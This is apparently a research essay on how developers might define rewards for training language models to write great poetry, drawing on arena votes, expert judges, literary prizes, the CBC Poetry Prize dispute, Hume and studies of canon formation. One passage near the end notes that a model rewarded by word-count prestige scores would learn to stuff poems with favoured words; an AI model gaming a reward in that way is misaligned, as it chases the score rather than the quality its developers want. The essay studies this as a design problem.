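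Real voters seem to differ, but it is hard to say how much. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent Chatbot Arena voters. The average correlation between a voter's own ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 when the same votes were scored with Elo, the rating system from chess. Gârbacea and colleagues see this as evidence that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste. Much of the gap seems more likely to be noise, because some of these people had cast only 25 votes, on all sorts of topics.

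A small study of stories provides cleaner evidence. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between stories by models that reason before writing and stories by models that don't. Overall, 55.2% of the votes went to the reasoning models, but individual readers differed widely. One chose the reasoning models' stories 80.0% of the time and another only 36.7%. Each reader cast about 60 votes, so chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

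Rankings for writing have further problems. Chakrabarty and colleagues examined 7,981 LM Arena comparisons labelled as creative writing, found that many weren't, and kept 1,959. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, runs its own blind vote but treats the results only as a limited check because few people vote. All these leaderboards rank models by their typical answers, so writing one great poem in 10,000 attempts would barely improve a model's rank.

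### Whose preferences should count

Foody told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that there is no correct answer to how labs should balance users and experts. He said the decision is up to researchers and product leaders at the labs, and that different labs will choose differently.

One reason to target the preferences of most users is that they are the people who will read the poems, while an expert panel may only be imposing its own fashion. Their votes are also plentiful, so a developer can measure small differences precisely. But lay readers tend to favour poems they can grasp at once, and their votes sometimes reflect enjoyment rather than a judgment of quality. Collecting more votes of this kind only measures enjoyment more precisely. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of preference ratings favoured a model's story over a human one, and in three of the four groups, most readers who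 judged the model's story kitschier still enjoyed it more.

A few experts are the better choice for someone looking for a 10. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, trained judges noticed more than lay judges did and agreed with one another far more. But experts don't solve the problem of divisive poems. If one of three thinks a poem is a masterpiece and the other two slightly prefer its rival, the poem loses two to one.

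The third possibility is to build **separate models of different tastes**. In the example of poems A and B, a reward model trained only on the 40% who love A would rank A first. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate model of each reader's preferences for stories. Critics and lay readers fell mostly into different clusters, which suggests that an average of the two may describe neither very well. A developer could also start from a written description of a taste. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a fiction editor who would rather publish a restrained story with little action than a brisk, neatly resolved one. This approach needs no votes from real editors, but it has the weaknesses of a rubric.

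There is a good argument for not averaging readers' preferences in poetry, even if one would average judgments elsewhere. A patient needs one answer about a drug dose, so doctors who disagree have to resolve it. A reader who dislikes a poem can skip it, while someone who loves it may remember it for life. A collection of divisive poems might therefore give every reader more than a collection of poems that nobody minds. If 40% of readers rate a poem a 10 and it is replaced by one with a higher average rating, those readers lose it and everyone else gets a poem they like only slightly better.

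A developer can keep some of this information in a single system. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of people who preferred each response rather than only the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each text. In their test on chatbot safety, penalising responses whose range extended to low scores made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful ones. A developer looking for great poems might instead reward texts whose range extends to high scores.

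Haghtalab and colleagues' proposal for leaderboards would also suit an anthology. Ideally, a list of ten poems would leave out no poem that more than a tenth of readers prefer to all ten. A poem that 40% of readers love most would then always be included. Their practical method guarantees only a looser version of this rule, although in their experiments it did better than guaranteed.

The danger is that some group will love almost any poem. If ten readers choose between two equally good poems at random, a given poem has about one chance in 1,000 of winning all ten votes. Among 1,000 such poems, about one will win unanimously by luck, and a developer who searches many small groups for favourites will find plenty of these. The developer can check for luck by showing the poem to new readers who share the group's taste. If they love it too, the first group's enthusiasm probably wasn't luck, though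 it may still have been due to fashion.

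## Prizes and lasting reputation as a target

A developer who doesn't trust a crowd of today's readers could use existing verdicts, either prizes or lasting reputations. Prize juries decide within months. Reputations take decades to form, but they are closer to what people mean by a 10, since most readers learn which poems are great from the canon, the works that later generations keep reprinting, teaching and praising. Cowen was describing how a canon forms when he said that humanity decides collectively what's a 10.

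### Machine-assisted winners

Writers who used AI have already won literary prizes, mostly for fiction. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, for short stories that show scientific imagination, permits the use of AI. Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs the award, reported in *日経「星新一賞」グランプリにしゃみずい氏* (2026) that 491 of the 2,107 entries were partly created by AI, up from 93 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the grand prize winner.

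The three winners who used AI did so in very different ways. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the grand prize winner apparently asked it only for the name of a fictional disease. Another winner said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". The third had ChatGPT produce initial material, then fixed its pronouns and logic and changed the ending. The result may not show that AI helped. If 23% of the general division had used AI and it made no difference to anyone's chances, there would be about a 4% chance that at least three of the four winners had used it. But Nikkei gives no separate figure for that division, and if the share there was 35%, the chance would be about 13%.

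A 2023 science fiction contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closer to a blind test. Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) notes that the rules did not ban AI. An organiser invited Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, to enter a machine-written story without telling the judges. Over 66 rounds of dialogue with a model, Shen got 43,061 words of draft, from which came a story of 5,915 words. China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024) reports that three of the six judges voted for the story, enough for a second prize, and that only one realised it was machine-written.

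However, a prize was fairly easy to win. The contest was mainly for beginners, and 90 of nearly 200 entries won something. A novelist on the jury who admired the story called it outstanding compared with beginners' work. Another juror thought it weak and disjointed but still gave it 72 points, compared with 27 for some human entries.

The most relevant case is a book of poems published under the name Liza Gennart. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited the poems it generated. By Yu's account, the book won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original poetry collection in 2021. GPT-2's text often became incoherent within a paragraph. If such a prize established ordinary parity, models would have reached it before ChatGPT existed. The jury more likely rewarded the whole project, including its novelty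 and the choices Husárová and Panák made.

### The dispute over the CBC Poetry Prize

On 26 November 2026, the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, gave its Poetry Prize to "The Hydrangea", a poem about grief by a previously unpublished writer from Vancouver. The next day, according to Trace & Address' *Defending the Human* (2026), the newsletter Discordia Review reported that the AI detector Pangram had classified the poem as 100% machine-written. Originality.ai, which sells a rival detector, scored it at 88%. The newsletter described its evidence as circumstantial, and Originality.ai said its scores are not proof.

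Nobody has established that the winner used AI, and he says the poem is entirely his own work and grew out of an autobiography about his mother's death. The CBC bars AI-generated text and has finalists sign a declaration that they used none, but its spokesperson would not say whether it was reviewing the entry, according to CityNews' *CBC literary prize dispute sparks another debate over AI allegations* (2026).

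Organisers can investigate such a claim properly. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that after a magazine made a similar accusation against the 2026 winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, investigators spent a month examining his drafts and file timestamps. They found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and he kept the award.

We could know for certain who wrote "The Hydrangea" and still not know how good it is. Audet (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly*, argues that it was weaker than the other finalists' poems, whoever wrote it. He complains that it uses the word "light" three times in 323 words and that its central symbol appears only at the end. Audet wrote after the accusation had spread, which may have made him harsher. But if he is right, well-qualified judges can give a national prize to an ordinary poem, since the jury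 included Karen Solie, a much-honoured poet.

### What a win shows

A jury nearly always has to choose a winner from the entries it receives. One exception was W. H. Auden, who refused to pick a winner in 1950 and 1955 as judge of the Yale Series of Younger Poets, according to *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013). A win therefore shows that one jury preferred a poem to the others in one pool, and the same poem might lose against stronger entries in another year. Ingrid Jendrzejewski, who judged a prose poem contest, wrote in The Prose Poem's *2026 Spring/Summer Results* (2026) that another judge, or the same judge at another time, might have produced radically different results.

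Juries also consider things other than literary quality. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Eyes on the Prizes* summarises the literary scholar James English's argument that a major award is a transaction in prestige, in which neither the giver nor the receiver is concerned purely with excellence. In 1901 the first Nobel Prize in Literature went to the French poet Sully Prudhomme, whom few people now read, though Tolstoy was still alive.

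One bad choice doesn't show that awards are worthless as predictions. In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, Ginsburgh (2003) tested them more systematically by comparing the Oscars for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the greatest films that appeared in the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Oscar did not go to that year's film with the highest standing now. For example, *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three lists, wasn't nominated for best picture, and that year's winner, *The Greatest Show on Earth*, is on none of the lists.

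Ginsburgh counted the editions of each book shortlisted for the Booker Prize for novels that were published 11 to 20 years after its nomination. The winner had more editions than every other book on its shortlist in only three of 14 cases, tied for the most in two and had fewer than at least one other book in nine. He concludes that awards are poor predictors of lasting quality.

This comparison puts the juries at a disadvantage because it sets one winner against the best of several rivals. With about five books on a typical shortlist, a winner picked at random would have come first in about three of the 14 cases, so the Booker juries did about as well as chance. The Oscar voters did better than chance. Ginsburgh and Weyers later used 15 lists of great films to study 66 ceremonies, and found that the winner was at least level with the best of the nominees in 35 of the 66 years. A random choice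 among five or more nominees would usually do so in about one year in five. But in 25 of the 66 years, the film with the highest later standing was not among the nominees.

Ginsburgh points out that he might have found a difference if he had compared the Booker winners with novels that never reached a shortlist. Juries may be good at excluding weak books even if they can't rank strong ones. Neither study covers poetry, and the number of editions partly measures how well a book sells.

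His third case, an international piano competition in Brussels, suggests that an award can also create the reputation it seems to predict. The organisers drew the order of performance by lot, and pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, tended to rank lower. Ginsburgh used the order and the pianists' sex to separate the effect of a high rank from the effect of talent, though sex is a questionable choice because it could affect a career other than through rank. A higher rank led to more recordings and better ratings from critics. If poetry prizes work similarly, a winner's later fame is not independent evidence that the jury was right.

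Prizes would also supply little data. Ginsburgh and Weyers cite a count of more than 2,000 literary prizes a year in France. If each had a shortlist of five, pairing every winner with the other four would give about 8,000 comparisons a year, fewer than a fifth of the training pairs that *LitBench* took from Reddit. The juries would have many different aims, and most of the comparisons would concern prose.

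### Hume's judges and the test of time

David Hume gives the classic argument for trusting lasting reputation in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He grants that people's tastes differ but denies that all tastes are equally good. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. Both turn out to be right, because the emptied barrel has an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

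Hume thought a good critic has this kind of delicacy, along with good sense, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. They are rare and hard to identify, but a work's merit becomes clearer with time. Envy and fashion can raise or lower its reputation for a while, but their effects fade when the people involved die and the work reaches other countries. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

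Altman's judge, who recognises a 10 without being able to write one, is much like Hume's good critic. In Hume's story, emptying a wine barrel proved the tasters right, but no such test exists for a new poem. Hume thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to call a molehill as high as Tenerife. Today *The Pilgrim's Progress* has far more readers than Addison's essays, and most critics would probably rank Bunyan higher. Hume had practice, good sense and wide reading, but a model trained on his verdict in 1757 would have learned a preference that later readers reversed.

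The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith objected in *Contingencies of Value* (1988) that time doesn't test anything by itself. People and institutions decide what to preserve, print and teach, and they favour works that serve their purposes. Once a work is established, teachers excuse its faults and find new meanings in it, and their pupils learn to judge other works by it. "Nothing endures like endurance," she wrote. On this view, readers in eighteenth-century London admired Homer partly because the city's critics had learned Greek at school.

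Spahr and Young, in *On Poets and Prizes*, describe how the privately funded American organisations that award poetry prizes also run recitation contests for students and often publish popular anthologies. A child may therefore come across a poem because one of these organisations once gave its author a prize.

Herrnstein Smith's argument is better at explaining how a work keeps its reputation than how it gained one. Schools could have taught thousands of other poems, and official favour often fails to secure a lasting reputation. Sully Prudhomme had both the Nobel and a seat in the Académie française, but neither kept him in print for long outside France. Her objection still weakens the inference from survival to quality, because Hume's argument requires readers in different centuries to judge independently, and they don't.

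### Dickinson, Hopkins and Ern Malley

Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems and saw about ten of them in print. After her death in 1886, her sister Lavinia found the manuscripts and pressed friends to get them published. The first selection, published in 1890, sold well, but the first complete edition that kept close to what she had written didn't appear until 1955.

Critics began to treat Gerard Manley Hopkins as a major poet only in the 1930s, four decades after his death in 1889. In 1876 a magazine run by his own religious order, the Jesuits, turned down "The Wreck of the Deutschland", now one of his most admired poems. His friend Robert Bridges kept the poems until 1918, when he published them with a warning about their oddity and obscurity. The 750 copies took about a decade to sell. A developer collecting poets' reputations would have found nothing about Hopkins in 1900 and only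 a minor curiosity in 1920.

Both poets support Hume to some extent, since readers came to admire them without much help from schools or juries. But each also depended on one or two people, such as Lavinia or Bridges, to keep the manuscripts safe, and nobody knows how many comparable poets had no such help. The canon is certainly missing some great poems, even though it may include few bad ones. A reward model that learned to score forgotten poems low would therefore sometimes give a low score to a poem that deserves a 10. The risk is greatest for poems that struck their first readers as odd.

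A poet's reputation can also change when readers learn how the poems were written. In 1943 two Australian poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, invented a dead mechanic named Ern Malley and wrote his complete works, by their account in a single afternoon. They took words and phrases from whatever books were at hand, and one poem opens with lines from an American report on draining mosquito breeding grounds. They sent the poems to Max Harris, the young editor of the modernist magazine *Angry Penguins*, who thought he had discovered a great poet and devoted much of an issue to him. When the hoax became public in June 1944, many people mocked Harris.

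McAuley and Stewart thought they had proved that admirers of such verse couldn't tell it from nonsense. Harris never stopped believing the poems were good, and later readers, including the American poet John Ashbery, agreed with him. In the early 1990s, a Penguin anthology of modern Australian poetry included all of Malley's poems. The two hoaxers were skilled writers and may have done better work when they stopped being careful. The story may also make the poems seem more interesting than they are, and no reader who knows it can read them as Harris first did.

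The case matters for machine poems because readers will usually know that a machine wrote them. If anthologists reject them for that reason, the poems' absence from the canon in 2100 won't show whether any of them is a 10.

### How much of a reputation is luck

Hopkins's reputation developed only once, so nobody can see how else it might have turned out. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds got around this problem by tracking how the popularity of the same songs developed in several separate groups of listeners. They set up a website where 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

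Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity with the participants who saw no counts.

In all eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so than among people who chose independently. Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. When the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with 2,930 new participants whose backgrounds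 and tastes were quite different.

A simple model shows how chance can look like a settled judgement. Suppose two equally good poems have each appeared in one anthology. Every later editor picks one of the two at random, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of past appearances. After many anthologies, each poem's share stops moving much, but it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is a one in five chance that one poem or the other ends up with more than 90% of the appearances. A critic looking back would see generations of editors agreeing, although only the earliest random choices determined which poem they favoured.

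Real editors read the poems, and some look for neglected ones. Readers can also return to a poem over a lifetime, while Salganik's participants could take part only once. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where reviews and marketing add to it. Different countries are a rough natural version of Salganik's eight worlds. Edgar Allan Poe was a central figure for French poets from Baudelaire onwards, while many English-speaking critics thought his verse tawdry. These worlds were not fully separate, though, since French admiration improved Poe's reputation at home.

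Familiarity might also create liking directly. The psychologist James Cutting (2003) counted how often books in Cornell University's libraries reproduced particular Impressionist paintings. When he showed people pairs of these paintings, adults, but not children, tended to prefer the one that appeared more often in the books, even though the adults recognised few of the paintings. When Cutting briefly showed the rarer paintings to a class of students during a course, the class no longer preferred the common ones. He concluded that exposure helps maintain a canon.

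The philosophers Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran (2013) suspected that exposure made students like the paintings more in Cutting's study because all the paintings were good. They repeated the classroom experiment with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful American whom critics despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. Students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more often, but exposure had no such effect on the Millais paintings. This supports Hume, since seeing the bad paintings more often apparently helped students see what was wrong with them.

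The two experiments are compatible. Repeated exposure may help people recognise bad work while still leading them to prefer whichever good work they see most. If so, a canon would be quite reliable at keeping out a 4 and much less reliable at separating an 8 from a 10, which is the distinction a developer would want from it. But two small studies of pictures are weak evidence for this, and Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides quality.

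### Predicting prestige from the words of a poem

*The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige* (Underwood and Sellers, 2016) tested whether a program could predict reputations from the poems, which would be impossible if reputations were entirely luck. Underwood and Sellers collected 360 volumes of poetry from 1820 to 1919 that leading British and American periodicals had reviewed, and another 360, mostly by obscure authors, chosen at random from a large digital library.

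Their statistical model used only the frequencies of 3,200 common words in each volume. It learned a positive or negative weight for each word, added up the weighted frequencies and converted the total into a probability that a periodical had reviewed the volume. The model that assessed a volume was trained without any of that author's other books, so a correct prediction about a book by Tennyson could not depend on matching its vocabulary to another of his books.

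| Who guessed | Correct |
|---|---|
| One model of the whole century | 79.2% |
| Models trained on 25 years and tested on the whole century | 76.8% |
| The whole-century model, on volumes from before 1840 | 66.7% |
| Scholars and graduate students, reading single pages | 64% |

The comparison with the readers is unfair because they had only a page each. The second row is surprising because literary histories describe several revolutions in taste during that century, yet a model trained on a quarter of the century did almost as well on the rest. Much the same words distinguished Byron from his obscure contemporaries in 1821 and T. S. Eliot from his in 1917.

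The model gave higher scores to volumes with concrete language and a dark mood. It gave high weights to "hollow", "blind" and "blank", and low ones to "homes", "valour" and the first-person plural, which were common in patriotic and religious verse. Later volumes also tended to score higher than earlier ones, even when the model was trained only on earlier ones. Poets seem to have gradually exaggerated qualities that already carried prestige, so the modernists' hard, concrete images look less like a break with the past. This continuity is encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict future taste from past taste.

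But the periodicals reviewed many poets whom hardly anyone reads now, and Underwood and Sellers counted a volume as reviewed even if the reviewer hated it. The reviewers' opinions correlated only weakly with the model's scores. The model classified 83.5% of American and Canadian writers correctly and 74.7% of British and Irish ones, probably because the library held a larger number of thoroughly obscure American books, so part of what it detected may not be taste. In a later study of fiction, *Finding the great divide*, Underwood (2017) found that prestige and sales were linked in the mid-nineteenth century and became less so afterwards, so a model of prestige in the earlier period may partly be a model of popularity.

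Underwood and Sellers say that their model "isn't judging quality". In their example, the end of Christina Rossetti's "Echo", the phrase "breath for breath" raised the model's score, but the last line, "As long ago, my love, how long ago", had no effect. They find that line beautiful and think it apt that a poem called "Echo" should end in repetition, but counting words can't capture that. If a developer used these scores as a reward, the language model would soon learn to fill its poems with blank, hollow things and never write "we".

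### Can a canon train a model?

A modern reward model processes words in order, so it could learn much more from the canon than a list of weights could. A developer might train it on thousands of pairs, each with a poem that lasted and a forgotten one from the same decade, to score the lasting poem higher. It could then score new poems immediately, so the training loop would not have to wait to find out which ones last.

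The labels would still be old, because a poem from 2026 may not have a settled reputation until 2076 or later. The reward model would have to apply what it learned from Keats and Dickinson to a kind of poem that neither of them wrote. If it learned their style too closely, it would reward imitations. Underwood and Sellers' results suggest that some broad preferences would carry over, but they don't show that any would carry over at the top of the scale. Underwood and Sellers' model also ignored metre and rhyme, so it could not have detected the arrival of free verse, which readers argued over at the time.

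Hindsight is a worse problem, because a reward model built from a current language model could recognise the famous poem in each pair and get nearly every pair right without learning what makes a poem good. Subtler clues could have the same effect. For example, editors have corrected and modernised famous poems, while a forgotten volume may survive only as a scan full of misread letters.

Removing the poets' names would not help, because the model has memorized the lines. Researchers would have to train a model from scratch only on texts published up to a certain date, say 1900. They could teach it to judge poems from reputations established by then, using poems from around 1800 that anthologies still printed in the 1890s and forgotten poems from the same magazines. They would also remove from the training data everything by poets who were still publishing after 1900, such as Yeats and Hardy,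 as Underwood and Sellers removed each author they tested.

The model would then judge poems first printed between 1900 and 1930, including Hopkins's. Each pair would contain two poems from the same period that reviewers had praised at the time, only one of which later anthologies kept. This would be much harder than telling Eliot from weak amateurs. The researchers would put every text into the same spelling and layout, and record the model's choices before anyone looked up the poems' reputations.

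With 200 pairs, a model guessing at random would score above 56% less than one time in 20, so a score of 60% would be fairly good evidence of foresight. The pairs would have to involve many different poets, because 200 pairs built around ten famous names are closer to ten observations than to 200. If the music experiment is any guide, some reputations are due to luck, so even a perfect judge of quality would be unlikely to score near 100%.

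The researchers should also test a current model on the pairs. It would presumably do far better, with much of its advantage coming from hindsight and some from greater ability. If the older model did badly, the result would be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1900 than current models train on, so the older model might fail because its limited training left it poor at interpreting poems, not because past taste is a bad guide. Underwood and Sellers' simple word counts would be a useful baseline. If the older model couldn't beat them, it would have learned little more than that gloomy, concrete poems tend to last.

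The most interesting pairs would be those that include a Hopkins poem. A model that preferred his poems despite the tastes of readers in 1900 would have done what Bridges only half managed. But the test would cover only poems by people who knew nothing of the judge. If a developer then used the model's scores as a reward, another model would be trained to write poems that score well, and success at predicting which human poets would last would not show that the judge could score those poems reliably.
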